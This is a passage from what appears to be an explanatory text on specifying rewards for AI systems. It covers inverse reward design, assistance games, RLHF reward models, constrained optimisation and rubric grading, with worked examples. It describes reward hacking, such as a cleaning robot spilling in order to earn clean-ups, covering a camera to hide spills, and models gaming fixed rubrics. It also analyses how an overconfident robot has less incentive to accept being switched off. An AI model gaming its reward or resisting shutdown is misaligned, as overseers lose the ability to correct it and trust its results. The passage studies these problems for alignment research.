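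The method also helps with a form of reward hacking. Suppose two sensors always agree in training about which cell is the target, but disagree about some new cells. A reward based on either sensor would explain the designer's choice equally well, so the cautious robot goes to a target that both sensors recognise.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that such a robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. Their experiments used only rewards that were simple weighted sums. The method can't recover a true reward that lies outside the set it considers, and it assumes that designers' errors are independent, though real designers may make the same mistake repeatedly.

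### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a robot keeps learning what a person wants while they work together. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) defines it as a game in which a human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). The reward depends on the state s, the human's action aᴴ, the robot's action aᴿ, and θ, which represents what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and updates these probabilities as it observes the human's actions.

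An older method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward from a person's behaviour by assuming that the behaviour is optimal. But someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible doesn't teach very well, because an observer never learns where the spare coffee is. In an assistance game, the human has a reason to teach, because the robot's later actions also affect the human's reward.

The paper illustrates this with office supplies. A human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. A robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. If θ = 0.49, a human working alone would make two staples, for a reward of 1.02. But a robot that assumes people act this way would conclude only that θ is below 0.5, so it would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, and the robot takes this to mean that θ is near 0.5,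 it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on the first two items but gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint strategy, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

The robot can also have a reason to ask questions. Suppose the cleaning robot assigns equal probability to its user wanting clean-ups (reward A) and wanting a clean room (reward B). If it never learns which, resting and spilling are both worth 5 on average. If it could ask at the start, it would earn 5.26 under A or 9 under B, an average of 7.13. It should therefore be willing to give up as much as 2.13 in reward to get an answer.

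Uncertainty can also give a robot a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose a planned action is worth either 10 or −10, switching off is worth 0, and the robot is 60% sure that the action is worth 10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average. Letting the human decide is worth 6 if the human never makes mistakes, and 3 if the human is wrong 30% of the time. But if the robot is 95% sure, acting is worth 9 and deferring to the same fallible human is worth only 6.5. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes the general point that a robot has less incentive to defer if it is too certain of what an irrational human wants. This is dangerous if the robot is wrong about what the human wants.

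For years, researchers could solve assistance games only with around ten or fewer possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The human can see a blueprint, but the assistant can't. Each correct block adds 1 to the reward and each incorrect one subtracts 1. PPO produced assistants that built almost nothing, apparently because most of their early guesses were wrong and reduced the reward. AssistanceZero instead trains a network to predict the blueprint and the human's next action, then uses these predictions to search through possible plans.

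Working alone, a simulated human needed 245 block placements and removals, compared with 241 with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 179 with AssistanceZero. Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. When a player removed a block from a wall that the assistant had built too high, the assistant removed the other blocks in that row.

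To train the assistant, the researchers needed a realistic model of how people build. Models that assumed people were nearly optimal predicted real players' actions poorly. The best assistants were trained with a model that combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions. The researchers also wrote the reward formula and chose the collection of houses, so the assistant was uncertain only about which house the player wanted. They have proposed a version of the method for language models but have not tested it.

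*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that an assistance game can represent uncertainty about *which* utility function a person has, but assumes that the person has one. If some values can't be compared, there may be no θ to learn. This matters little for building a house from a blueprint, but could matter a great deal for an assistant that helps someone choose between a career and a family.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

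People can often recognise good behaviour without being able to write a formula for it or demonstrate it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents using only people's choices between pairs of video clips of the agents' behaviour, each one or two seconds long. A reward model learned to predict these choices, and reinforcement learning trained the agents on the rewards it predicted while people continued to compare new clips.

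The reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If the model gives two outputs the scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an equivalent version, in which each output has a positive strength, the exponential of its score, and its chance of winning is its share of the two outputs' combined strength. Scores of 2 and 1 give the first output a 73% chance of winning, and scores of 4 and 1 give it a 95% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Each comparison raises the chosen output's score relative to the other's, in proportion to the chance the model gave the other output. A win that the model gave a 27% chance therefore has nearly three times the effect of one it gave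 a 73% chance.

Suppose people compare letters of condolence two at a time. They prefer letter A to letter B in 80 of 100 comparisons, and B to letter C in 60 of 100. The best-fitting difference in score is log(80/20), or 1.39, between A and B, and log(60/40), or 0.41, between B and C. The model predicts that people would prefer A to C about 86% of the time, although nobody has compared them. The scores could be 1.79, 0.41 and 0, or each could be 100 higher, because only the differences affect the predictions. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns, a reward model's raw score is not an absolute measure of quality.

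With 700 comparisons, Christiano and colleagues' method nearly matched training on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The results on Atari games were more mixed. In Qbert, the agent trained on human choices never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are hard to judge. In another experiment, a program that knew the true reward made the choices instead of people. When the program compared only clips from the start of training, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. New comparisons let people correct the reward model as the agent's behaviour changes.

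### What unlimited comparisons leave open

In their work on partial identifiability, Skalse and colleagues ask which rewards would remain possible even after infinitely many comparisons. If people compare all possible pieces of behaviour, including single steps, and their errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, only the rewards for impossible events remain unknown. If they compare only complete runs, the data also cannot rule out an added potential-based bonus whose potential is the same in every starting state. Neither kind of ambiguity affects which policies are optimal in that environment.

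People who never make mistakes can provide less information than people who sometimes do. Suppose they always choose outcome X over Y, and Y over Z. Rewards of 10, 9 and 0 fit their choices, and so do rewards of 10, 1 and 0. An action that leads to X or Z with equal chance is worth 5 on average, so it is worse than getting Y for sure under the first set of rewards and better under the second. If people instead made mistakes as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, they would choose Y over Z almost every time under the first set but only 73% of the time under the second, so the frequency of their mistakes would show how much better Y is than Z.

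The remaining ambiguity matters more if the environment changes. For example, comparisons made in rooms without vases don't determine the reward for breaking one. Skalse and colleagues show that combining two sources of data can reduce the ambiguity if each rules out rewards that the other allows. They suggest collecting data from several environments.

### How raters' errors enter the reward

These theorems assume that people choose according to the formula. Christiano and colleagues allowed for one departure by assuming that people choose at random 10% of the time, since people can choose carelessly even when the comparison is obvious. Random errors mostly shrink the differences between scores. For example, if people would prefer one answer 90% of the time but choose at random in a fifth of comparisons, they choose it 82% of the time. The fitted difference falls from 2.20 to 1.52, but the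 better answer still gets the higher score.

Systematic errors are worse. If raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the reward model learns to score the longer one about 0.41 higher, and more data only makes that estimate more precise. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models for several such biases. The models disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of evaluations, and the training data for widely used reward models showed a related imbalance between the answers people chose and the ones they rejected. The study suggests that training can magnify a small bias in the data.

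Raters may also have no settled preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up an answer on the spot, especially about values. In two datasets, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. If the inconsistency had been pure noise, removing those raters should have had a smaller effect on the averages.

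Sometimes raters disagree because they want different things. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds too long. If half the raters always prefer the detailed answer and half always prefer the short one, a Bradley–Terry model gives both answers the same score, which matches no rater's preference. A separate model for each group would fit better, but someone would have to decide which group's preferences to follow for each user.

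### Adding constraints

Designers can also express some requirements as limits separate from the reward. A constrained MDP adds a cost function to the usual model, and the solution is the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected discounted cost is at most a limit d.

Suppose the cleaning robot earns 1 for each clean-up, as under reward A, and each spill has a cost of 1. At γ = 0.9, a robot that cleans up whenever the room is dirty has a discounted clean-up count of

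clean-ups = 1 + 0.9 × spills

because each spill allows another clean-up one step later. Without a limit, the best policy makes a discounted 4.74 spills. With d = 0, the robot cleans up once and rests. The constraint has repaired a faulty reward, but only because the designer had realised that spilling was the problem.

The usual way to find the best policy is to charge the robot a price for each unit of cost. This price is the Lagrange multiplier, λ. For a given λ, the robot maximises

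clean-ups − λ × spills = 1 + (0.9 − λ) × spills

The agent should spill as often as possible if λ is below 0.9 and never spill if λ is above 0.9. The training algorithm raises λ when the cost exceeds the limit and lowers it when the cost is below the limit.

Suppose the limit d is 1, λ starts at 0, and after each round the algorithm adds to λ 0.1 times the discounted spills minus the limit. The robot's discounted spills total 4.74 in each of the first three rounds, so λ rises to 0.37, 0.75 and 1.12. The robot then stops spilling, and λ falls by 0.1 each round until it drops below 0.9 and the spilling starts again. In the long run the robot spills in about a fifth of the rounds, which gives an average of 1 discounted spill per round. A single policy can achieve the same average by spilling at random on about 12% of its steps in a clean room, for a return of 1.9.

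A designer who put a fixed penalty for spills in the reward would need to know that the critical value was 0.9. A penalty of 0.8 would produce 4.74 spills, and a penalty of 1 would produce none. No fixed penalty makes one spill the unique best choice, because at exactly 0.9 every amount of spilling is equally good. The critical penalty also depends on the discount factor γ, falling to 0.5 at γ = 0.5, whereas a limit of zero spills rules them out at any γ.

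Researchers have also used this method with neural networks. In 2019 an OpenAI team found that simulated robots trained with an adjustable multiplier roughly stayed within safety limits, though they earned less reward. In 2023 researchers at Peking University applied the method to a language model and called their version Safe RLHF. People judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and the researchers trained one model to predict each judgement. They then trained the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping harm below a limit, and reported that it became more helpful and less harmful.

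Somebody still has to specify the constraints. A limit on spills doesn't stop the robot from hanging a cloth over the camera's lens, and if the same camera counts the spills, the cloth would hide those too. In Safe RLHF, the limit applies to a learned model of harm, which can be wrong in the same ways as any other reward model. A limit on the average also allows rare disasters, so a car limited to 0.001 crashes per trip can still crash once in a thousand trips. The multiplier doesn't prevent violations during training either. In the example, the robot made its worst messes in the first three rounds, while the multiplier was still too low.

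### Grading against written rubrics and principles

For an open-ended task, a designer can write down what a good answer looks like and have a language model check for it. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares pairs of answers against written principles, and its choices are used to train a reward model. A rubric is a more specific list of criteria, which a judge model can use to score each answer directly. Written criteria are easier to read and revise than thousands of comparisons. The survey by Yang and colleagues describes attempts to have one language model extract the rules and another apply them.

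A fixed rubric is still a proxy, as the falling scores on medical and science questions in earlier experiments showed. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to write short stories. With a fixed rubric, the training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the model's win rate against its original version did not consistently improve.

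The stories also contained artefacts. Their score for repeated phrases rose from 11.51 before training to 13.58, and some included stray non-English text. In one story, a string of symbols replaced a name. The rubric covered plot, characters and style, but had no criterion for meaningless text. People rarely think to state such a requirement, and a similar omission led to the upside-down Lego brick.

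Motwani and colleagues instead introduce the criteria one at a time. For each prompt the model writes eight stories, and a frozen copy of the original model compares them in pairs on a single criterion. A story's reward is the fraction of the other seven that it beats. Every 100 steps the researchers add another of the 13 criteria. The newest criterion receives half the total weight, and the earlier ones share the rest. They chose this interval because, when they trained on a single criterion, scores on that criterion kept rising but overall quality peaked at around step 100.

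The method relies on the model being better at judging stories than at writing them. Motwani and colleagues express the benefit of choosing between two answers as

gain in quality = (average difference in quality) × (judge's skill above chance)

Suppose two answers differ in quality by 0.2 on average, and the judge picks the better one 70% of the time, whatever the size of the difference. The average gain over picking at random is 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.04. If the judge picks the better one only 40% of the time, the gain is −0.02, which is worse than picking at random. If all the answers are equally good, the gain is zero.

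| Measure | Fixed rubric | Criteria added gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the original model on FictionBench | 57.5% | 73.9% |
| Repetition score (original model: 11.51) | 13.58 | 7.52 |
| Improvement on HealthBench | 8.26% | 14.60% |
| Improvement on HealthBench's expert-validated subset | 7.53% | 25.38% |

FictionBench compares stories, and HealthBench tests answers to health questions. Three professional annotators also preferred the new model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time, but they didn't compare those stories with the fixed-rubric model's.

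The order of the criteria seems to matter little, since three random orders did at least as well on FictionBench as the researchers' planned order. Much of the improvement there came from comparing stories in pairs, which gave a win rate of 69.6% even when all the criteria applied from the start. On another writing test, this simpler version with all the criteria applied at once scored slightly higher than the full method. One of three outside judges gave the new model's stories a slightly lower rubric score than the original model's, but preferred the new model's stories in direct comparisons.

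Some criteria are easier to judge than others. "Does the response list all side effects of any suggested treatment?" has a fairly definite answer, while "does the story have a clear plot structure?" leaves more room for disagreement. Even expert readers agree only moderately about creative writing. The researchers wrote the criteria for both tasks by hand, and the gradual method would not add any they had forgotten.

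### What someone still has to get right

Each of these methods moves part of the specification problem from the reward formula to somewhere else. The vase that the designer forgot to mention shows where it goes:

| Method | What someone must still write down or judge correctly | What could protect the vase |
|---|---|---|
| Reward as evidence: inverse reward design | The environments the designer had in mind, the possible true rewards, and the kinds of error designers make | The absence of vases from training, which leaves their weight uncertain |
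| Reward as evidence: assistance game | The range of goals a person might have, and how people act on them | A person's reaction when the robot gets close to the vase |
| Human comparisons | Which of two examples is better | A clip in which a vase breaks, and a rater who notices |
| Constraints | What counts as a violation, how to measure it and how much to allow | A limit on breakages |
| Rubrics and principles | The criteria, and whether an output meets them | A criterion about damage, or a judge that treats damage as part of cleaning badly |

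Only inverse reward design could protect the vase even if no one had noticed it or written a rule covering it. But the same caution would make the robot avoid a new doormat that it should clean. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that letting the robot ask the designer follow-up questions will be key to solving this problem. The designer would then not need to think of vases and doormats in advance, but would have to answer correctly when the robot asked about them.
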